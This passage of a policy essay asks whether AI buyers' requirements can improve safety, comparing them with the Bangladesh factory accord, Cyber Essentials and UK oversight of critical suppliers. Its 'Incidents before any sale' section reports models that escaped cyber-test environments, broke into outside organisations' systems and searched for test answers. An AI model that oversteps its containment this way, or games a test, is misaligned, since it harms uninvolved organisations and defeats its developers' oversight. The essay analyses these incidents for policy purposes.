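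Factories complied with the law more where the buyers enforced it, and objective measures of safety improved slightly. Boudreau found no reduction in wages, employment or productivity. The gains were largest at well-managed factories. Badly managed factories did not improve, and their workers became less satisfied with their jobs.

The effect was small partly because every factory in the experiment already supplied the Alliance's members and faced their building inspections. The study therefore measured what committees added to those inspections, not how much safer the inspections had made the buildings. It still shows that a requirement from buyers can improve safety. Enforcement was assigned at random, so the selection of careful factories can't explain the result.

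### Britain's Cyber Essentials

Since October 2014, the British government has required many of its suppliers to hold a Cyber Essentials certificate, mainly those that handle personal information or provide certain IT services. The certificate covers five basic protections, such as installing security updates and limiting who has administrator access. A company gets the ordinary certificate by answering questions about its systems, and an assessor reviews the answers. The stricter certificate, Cyber Essentials Plus, also requires the assessor to test the systems.

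The protections work against common attacks. In *Basic Cyber Hygiene: Does It Work?* (2019), Such and colleagues tested them against 200 known vulnerabilities on networks like those of small companies, and found that the protections at least partly dealt with nearly all the vulnerabilities. The study tested the protections themselves, but a certified company may not keep them all in place for the whole year.

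The government also says that organisations with Cyber Essentials make 92% fewer insurance claims. That figure could mislead a buyer, because careful companies are more likely to apply for the certificate. Suppose 1,000 careful companies make eight claims a year between them and 1,000 careless companies make 100, whether or not they are certified. If only the careful companies get certificates, certified companies make 92% fewer claims even though the certificate has prevented none. If the government then forced the careless companies to get certified, they would still make 100 claims. In practice the protections do stop attacks, so the real effect is probably somewhere between nothing and 92%.

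A requirement that leaves companies no choice gives better evidence. St. James's Place, a British wealth manager, required the roughly 2,800 advice businesses in its network to get Cyber Essentials Plus certification, and it reported an 80% fall in security incidents. Careful businesses choosing to get certified can't explain the fall, because careless ones had to get certified too. But there was no comparison group, and the company may have tightened its security in other ways at the same time. A stronger study would take suppliers that had to get certified to keep a government contract and compare them with similar companies just outside the rule, before and after it began.

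### What the successes have in common

A supplier that cares only about profit will meet a buyer's requirement when

cost of complying < chance of getting caught × chance that buyers then leave × profit lost if they do

Suppose a factory makes a profit of $1,000,000 a year and safety work would cost it $300,000 a year. If a brand that accounts for 20% of that profit threatens to leave unless the work is done, the factory stands to lose only $200,000, so it ignores the demand. If four such brands act together, it stands to lose $800,000, so it does the work. But if inspectors would notice the problem only half the time, and the brands would leave in only half of those cases, the expected loss falls back to $200,000.

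The table applies the same questions to the main cases.

| | Who demanded it | How buyers check | Cost of refusing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No training on business data** | Many customers separately | Mostly rely on the contract | Lost sales | OpenAI changed its default |
| **Copyright indemnity** | Many customers separately | Read the contract | Lost sales | Microsoft and others now offer one |
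| **Safer software** | JPMorgan alone | Evidence from suppliers | None stated in the letter | No clear change in products |
| **Any lawful use of Claude** | The Pentagon alone | Read the contract | Exclusion from military work | Anthropic refused |
| **Safer factories** | Over 200 brands, with unions | Independent engineers | Losing every signatory's orders | Factories fixed most hazards |
| **Basic computer security** | The British government | Yearly certificate | Losing the contract | Probably fewer successful attacks |

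Customers won the two concessions from AI vendors without organising, because they all wanted the same things, which were cheap to provide, and they could see at once whether a vendor was offering them. Reducing harmful errors would cost a developer more, buyers can't see error rates in a contract, and a bank and a hospital would count different things as errors. Customers who want fewer harmful errors would probably have to organise, as the buyers from the Bangladeshi factories did.

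Few AI buyers act together as the brands did. A developer would find it hard to ignore a joint demand from its largest customers, but some of those customers may compete with one another, and competitors who agree not to buy from a supplier can break competition law. Their legal risk would be lower if they agreed on a test and each decided separately what to do about a developer that failed it. American states and hospitals could act together more easily, since states already share contracts and most hospitals buy supplies through group purchasing organisations.

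Inspection of AI is further behind. Brundage and colleagues observe that AI systems get less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products or food supply chains. The evaluators now working inside Anthropic and OpenAI are the closest equivalent to the Accord's engineers, but customers don't appoint them and haven't agreed to act on what they find. Buyers would also have to keep adding to the hazards evaluators check for, or the evaluators would miss some, as the Accord's inspections missed boilers.

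AI buyers' strongest source of leverage is the threat to leave, since many can switch developers fairly easily. But few seem to have said in advance which safety failures would make them switch. Unless they do, a developer has no reason to think that a failed test would reduce its sales.

The supplier must also be able to do what buyers ask. The large developers have the money and staff, but a small vendor that builds on their models may be more like Boudreau's badly managed factories, where enforcement did not improve safety. Buyers could help such a vendor, as the Accord's brands did by making repairs affordable. For instance, a group of hospitals could pay to build a shared set of test charts, let every vendor use some of them during development, and keep the rest for the test that decides who gets the contract.

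## Harms that customers' requirements do not reach

Without outside pressure, a company mostly asks its suppliers to prevent losses that it would otherwise bear itself. Even careful buyers of AI may therefore do little about harm to strangers, failures that hit many firms at once, or accidents at a developer before it has anything to sell. The clothing brands in the Bangladesh Accord did help pay for fire doors that protected factory workers, but only after a disaster and under an agreement that unions could enforce.

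### Harm to people outside the deal

Suppose a bank and a criminal are both customers of the same developer. The bank uses the model to summarise complaints, and the criminal uses it to break into a small manufacturer's computers. The developer could add a filter that blocks most requests for help with such attacks. The bank would gain almost nothing from the filter, which might refuse an innocent request from the bank's security team. The manufacturer would gain a lot, but it has no contract with the developer. Economists call the harm to the manufacturer an externality, because it falls on someone outside the deal and so is not reflected in the price.

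If the filter costs $10 million a year and prevents $50 million of losses, the developer should run it. But if only 10% of those losses would fall on the developer's customers, the filter is worth at most $5 million to them. Even if they bargained together and paid the developer that full amount, the developer would still lose $5 million a year on the filter. Customers would have to bear at least 20% of the losses for their payments to cover the cost.

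OpenAI and Anthropic put filters on the models they release to keep people from using them for cyberattacks. Customers' demands may be part of the reason, but the companies also have to worry about lawsuits, new laws and scandals, and some of their staff care about the harm itself.

Outsiders can also lose when every system does what its owner wants. Suppose thousands of savers each have an AI agent that moves their money at the first rumour of trouble at a bank. Each saver is right to want a fast agent, but together the agents could drain the bank before anyone checked whether the rumour was true. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which looks for threats to the whole financial system, gave a similar warning in November 2026. The committee believes the most important financial functions still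 make limited use of agents.

The Bank is studying simulated markets in which AI agents manage portfolios. Breeden told MPs that such work could explore how an agent's goals should take account of public policy. Savers are unlikely to ask for that when they choose an agent, because an agent that was slower to move their money would leave it at risk while other savers got theirs out.

Regulators and courts can make companies take harm to outsiders into account by making them pay for it. Making the buyer pay works best when its own use does the harm, as when a lender's model rejects people who would have repaid. It works badly when another customer misuses the model, because the bank can't control what the criminal does. The developer has some control over that. If it had to pay a quarter of the $50 million, the filter would save it $12.5 million and cost $10 million, so it would run it. It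 might then raise its prices, and the bank would pay a little towards protecting the manufacturer.

The law cannot yet do this reliably. A victim would first have to find out which model the criminal used. Business Quarter reports that, even for ordinary transactions by agents, the Bank's committee sees unresolved questions about who is accountable and who should compensate people when something goes wrong. Financial firms will need to establish which system started a transaction, for whom and with what authority. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by British MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, also lists liability and redress among the gaps in the country's rules.

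### One hundred firms and one supplier

Suppose 100 firms each have a 1% chance a year that their AI system fails badly. On average, one firm a year has a failure, whether the firms use 100 unrelated systems or share one that fails for everybody at once. But with the shared system, most years have no failures, and about one year in 100 has a failure that hits all 100 firms.

| | Independent systems | One shared system |
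|---|---|---|
| **Average number of failures a year** | 1 | 1 |
| **Chance that no firm has a failure** | 37% | 99% |
| **Chance that five or more firms do** | 0.3% | 1% |
| **Chance that all 100 do** | Practically nil | 1% |

If 100 firms use independent systems that each have a 1% chance of failing in a given year, the chance that all of them fail in the same year is 1 in 10^200. If the firms share one system, it is 1%. The shared system also looks safer for a long time, because in 99 years out of 100 nothing goes wrong at any firm. A firm that tests its own system finds a 1% risk in both cases.

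Failures usually do more damage when they happen together. If one bank's payments stop working, its customers can use another bank's card, but they might not be able to buy food if every bank's payments stop at once. Suppose 100 companies each use a system that has a 1% chance of failing in a given year. A single failure costs the public $1 million, but 100 at once cost $1 billion because nobody has an alternative. The average cost is then about $1 million a year if the systems fail independently and $10 million if the companies all share one system.

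An individual firm may have less to lose from failing along with its rivals than from failing alone, even though a shared failure can harm the public more. If only its system fails, customers leave for its rivals and the board asks who chose the supplier. If every rival fails on the same day, customers have nowhere to go and the managers can say that everyone made the same choice.

The shared system may also be the better product. If its chance of failure is 0.5% instead of 1%, switching is prudent for each firm because it halves the firm's own risk. But once all 100 firms have switched, the public's average loss is $5 million a year (0.5% of $1 billion), five times what it was with independent systems.

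Splitting the firms evenly between two suppliers would make it less likely that they all go down together. If each supplier has an independent 1% chance of failing, the chance that all 100 firms go down falls from 1% to 0.01%, although the chance that at least 50 do rises to about 2%. No single firm has much reason to switch suppliers to reduce this shared risk, especially if it would have to validate a new model.

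When companies share a model, it can do harm in ordinary decisions as well as in breakdowns. Suppose each of ten lenders wrongly rejects 10% of the applicants who would repay. If their errors are independent, someone whom one lender rejects can almost certainly borrow from another. If all ten use the same model and the same data, 10% of good applicants can't borrow from any of them. Each lender's error rate is the same in both cases, so its validators would not notice the difference. Real lenders fall in between, because even different models often learn from similar data.

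*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proves a related result for hiring. Firms can make worse hires overall when they all use the same algorithm, even if it ranks candidates more accurately than any firm's own recruiters, because separate recruiters make different mistakes.

Institutions that use the same AI technology could face shared risks even if one uses it for credit scoring and another for fraud detection, according to European Central Bank (ECB) research published on 18 November and reported in EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026). The research appears in the ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026), whose foreword warns about relying heavily on a few suppliers.

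Using different models may not be enough either. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record a discussion among people from banks, technology companies and universities. Some of them said that systems built on different models could still fail together because they act quickly, with little supervision, and depend on the same services. For example, a bank that buys two developers' models through one cloud company depends on that company for both.

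Many companies spread their purchases across vendors. *One in five enterprises can't stop a runaway AI agent's spending* (Plumb, 2026) reports on a survey in which the median company ran three platforms for managing AI agents. Companies did this partly to avoid lock-in and partly because they did not fully trust any one vendor's security. Using several platforms gives each company some protection, but if most companies choose the same three, they could still have failures at the same time.

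Wraight reported that British financial firms now get 53% of their most important AI systems from third parties. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, warns that recent advances in AI are making the financial system more interconnected through common technologies and providers. It also describes cyberattacks and operational failures as a more prominent threat to stability than before.

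The trade body UK Finance notes that a precautionary shutdown by a leading AI developer could disrupt many firms at once, and that the Bank's committee counts such developers among the suppliers many firms depend on. If a developer finds a dangerous fault in a model, switching it off may be right for most users but still stop payments at several banks. Members of the Bank's consortium raised the same worry about emergency off switches inside financial firms.

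Each firm has its own reason to keep a tested fallback, because the fallback also helps when only that firm fails. But the firm will probably choose one that suits an isolated failure, such as sending customers to another payment company, which might also be down in a wider failure.

### Britain's power over critical suppliers

A government can supervise a supplier that many banks share, even though no bank can make its rivals choose a different one. In 2021 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee concluded that reliance on a few cloud companies and other suppliers could threaten financial stability without more direct oversight, according to HM Treasury (2024). In 2023 Parliament gave the Treasury the power to name a supplier as a "critical third party". The Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority then oversee the services that supplier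 sells to the financial sector.

The Treasury took three years to use this power. Meanwhile, a cloud outage in October 2025 hit many financial firms, according to Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties*. In January 2026, MPs on the Treasury Committee said they could not see why the Treasury had been so slow. They wanted it to name the major AI and cloud providers by the end of the year.

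The Treasury has so far designated cloud providers as critical third parties, but not specialist AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic. The first four suppliers, designated from 13 July 2026, were businesses belonging to Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Oracle, according to the UK government's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*. On 17 November the Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3, which supply services such as investment software and payment systems. *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* (Wraight, 2026) reports that the government expects the total, now nine, to stay small. Breeden told MPs in an April letter that an AI provider could qualify if its failure would threaten financial stability.

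The regulators can demand information from these suppliers, assess how well they would cope with a disruption, and make rules that bind them. Compare the Cloud's *The Bank of England Now Oversees Your Cloud Provider* lists duties for the suppliers, such as testing their response to serious scenarios and reporting incidents to regulators and affected firms. A single bank would struggle to get the same from a cloud company by contract, and it might never hear about an incident that affected only other customers.

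The oversight covers only the systemic services that these suppliers sell to financial firms. Hospitals and publishers that use the same clouds may benefit from any improvements, but the regulators do not act for them. Microsoft and Google also sell AI models through their clouds, so the regulators may be able to ask about some of the AI that banks use, but they probably have no power over how those models are trained. The regime also aims mainly to keep services running, and a model can stay online while producing inaccurate assessments of borrowers at every bank that uses it.

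In the example with 100 firms, oversight would have to cut the shared supplier's chance of failure from 1% to 0.1% to bring the public's average loss back to $1 million. Oversight could also reduce the $1 billion loss by ensuring that firms recover quickly. Nobody can yet tell how much the British regime will achieve, since it has applied to its first suppliers for less than five months. The regulators are still consulting on how to recover the regime's costs, with replies due by 19 January 2027 (Financial News' *Regulators seek views on how to recover cost of overseeing cloud providers* (2026)).

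The EU named 19 technology suppliers as critical to finance in November 2025, and British and European regulators agreed in January 2026 to cooperate on overseeing them (Insurance Journal, *UK Regulators Agree Deal to Coordinate With EU*, 2026). Cooperation matters because the same few companies serve banks in both the UK and the EU.

### Incidents before any sale

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had left a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. OpenAI had been testing how good the models were at cyberattacks, with some of the usual safeguards turned off, and the models searched for the answers to the test. One of the models was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion.

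Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models had entered the systems of three outside organisations. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but a mistake in the test setup had left them connected. Anthropic had managed to reach two of the organisations, and neither had noticed.

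In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, that its first search had missed. It then widened the search to about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. In July, Anthropic had described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to faults in the models, but it later concluded that the models had been reckless and had tended to explain away evidence that the systems they were attacking were real.

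Other organisations had similar problems. On 4 August, OpenAI (2026) described further incidents during tests by Britain's AI Security Institute and by Irregular, a company that tests models for developers. Axios' *AI agents have a history of escaping tests* (2026) reported that Meta was also investigating how its agents had got into other companies' systems during tests. All four of Anthropic's incidents took place in tests that Irregular had built, so the developers had a shared failure of their own, which The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* calls a problem in the supply chain for testing.

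A customer's tests of a finished product would probably not have revealed this danger. A bank tests a model that is on sale, with its safeguards on, but the incidents involved models with some safeguards off, including prototypes that were never going to be sold. If Anthropic is right that the behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, a bank could reasonably conclude that the product was safe enough for its own work. Under the exposure formula, a bank has no exposure as a deployer to a prototype it never uses, but Hugging Face was exposed to a prototype it wasn't using.

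Some requirements could add to the risk. All these incidents happened during tests of what the models could do, which developers need in order to choose safeguards. If customers insist on more such tests, developers and their partners will run more of them, and each test is another chance for a containment failure. This is a reason to contain the tests properly rather than abandon them, because without them developers would know less about the models they sell.

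### What customers did afterwards

Public evidence doesn't show whether business customers cancelled orders or changed contracts because of the incidents. In Plumb's article, published a month after OpenAI's first disclosure, Anthropic led by a wide margin among the agent platforms that companies were considering next. That hardly suggests a boycott, but some or all of the companies may have answered before the news came out.

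Palazzolo's *It's Contract Renewal Season, But Some Customers Aren't Biting* describes many large customers renegotiating their annual contracts with developers, possibly over price alone. Anthropic's revenue growth also slowed in the quarter when it disclosed its incidents, but Mowshowitz gave other reasons for the slowdown.

Advice to businesses focused on their own agents. TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) covers how companies can limit what agents do, contain failures and recover from them. Security specialists quoted by Axios recommended treating an agent like an employee who might turn against the company, giving it few permissions and logging everything it does. A bank that follows this advice protects itself and its customers, but it does not protect other companies that a developer's test might hit.

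The developers did make changes that slowed their own work. OpenAI tightened controls on its research systems, accepting that this would delay its research. By early September, both OpenAI and Anthropic had paused some training (Nolan, *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, 2026). OpenAI paused training of its latest models later that month, hours after disclosing that it was reviewing more incidents (Slashdot, *After Dozens of Incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, OpenAI Pauses Model Training*, 2026). Fear of losing customers may have played a part, but so may fear of regulators, or alarm at what the models had done.

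### Requiring audits of the developer's conduct

Customers can set requirements that go beyond the product. A bank could refuse to buy from a developer unless independent auditors examine how the developer contains its tests, including tests of models it will never sell. In its August statement, OpenAI promised to review how it isolates and monitors outside tests, when it stops them and how it tells people about incidents. Auditors could start by checking those practices.

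A bank could have selfish reasons to ask for an audit. Suppose an accident during testing has a 2% chance each year of forcing the developer to suspend its service, which would cost the bank $500,000. The bank's average loss is then $10,000 a year, and an audit that halves the chance of an accident saves it $5,000 a year. A thousand such customers would save $5 million, enough to pay for an audit that costs $2 million. The audit would also protect outsiders, even though the customers wanted it for their own benefit. As with other shared audits, customers would have to split the cost or make the developer pay.

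The auditors would need a lot of access. Anthropic missed one incident when it first checked its own records, and its first account of the other three was more favorable to its models than its second. It has since agreed to let METR investigate all four for an initial eight weeks, which can be extended, with access to staff and to records from outside the period when the incidents happened. But Anthropic chose to sign that agreement, and a hospital that buys AI through a vendor has no obvious way to insist on a similar one.

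An audit also only helps customers decide whether to leave a developer. If auditors tell a bank that a developer is running dangerous tests on a badly isolated network, the bank can take its business elsewhere, but the tests can carry on. *Guardrails for growth*, which comes from a group of MPs, lists enforceable containment and a power to stop among the things missing from British law.
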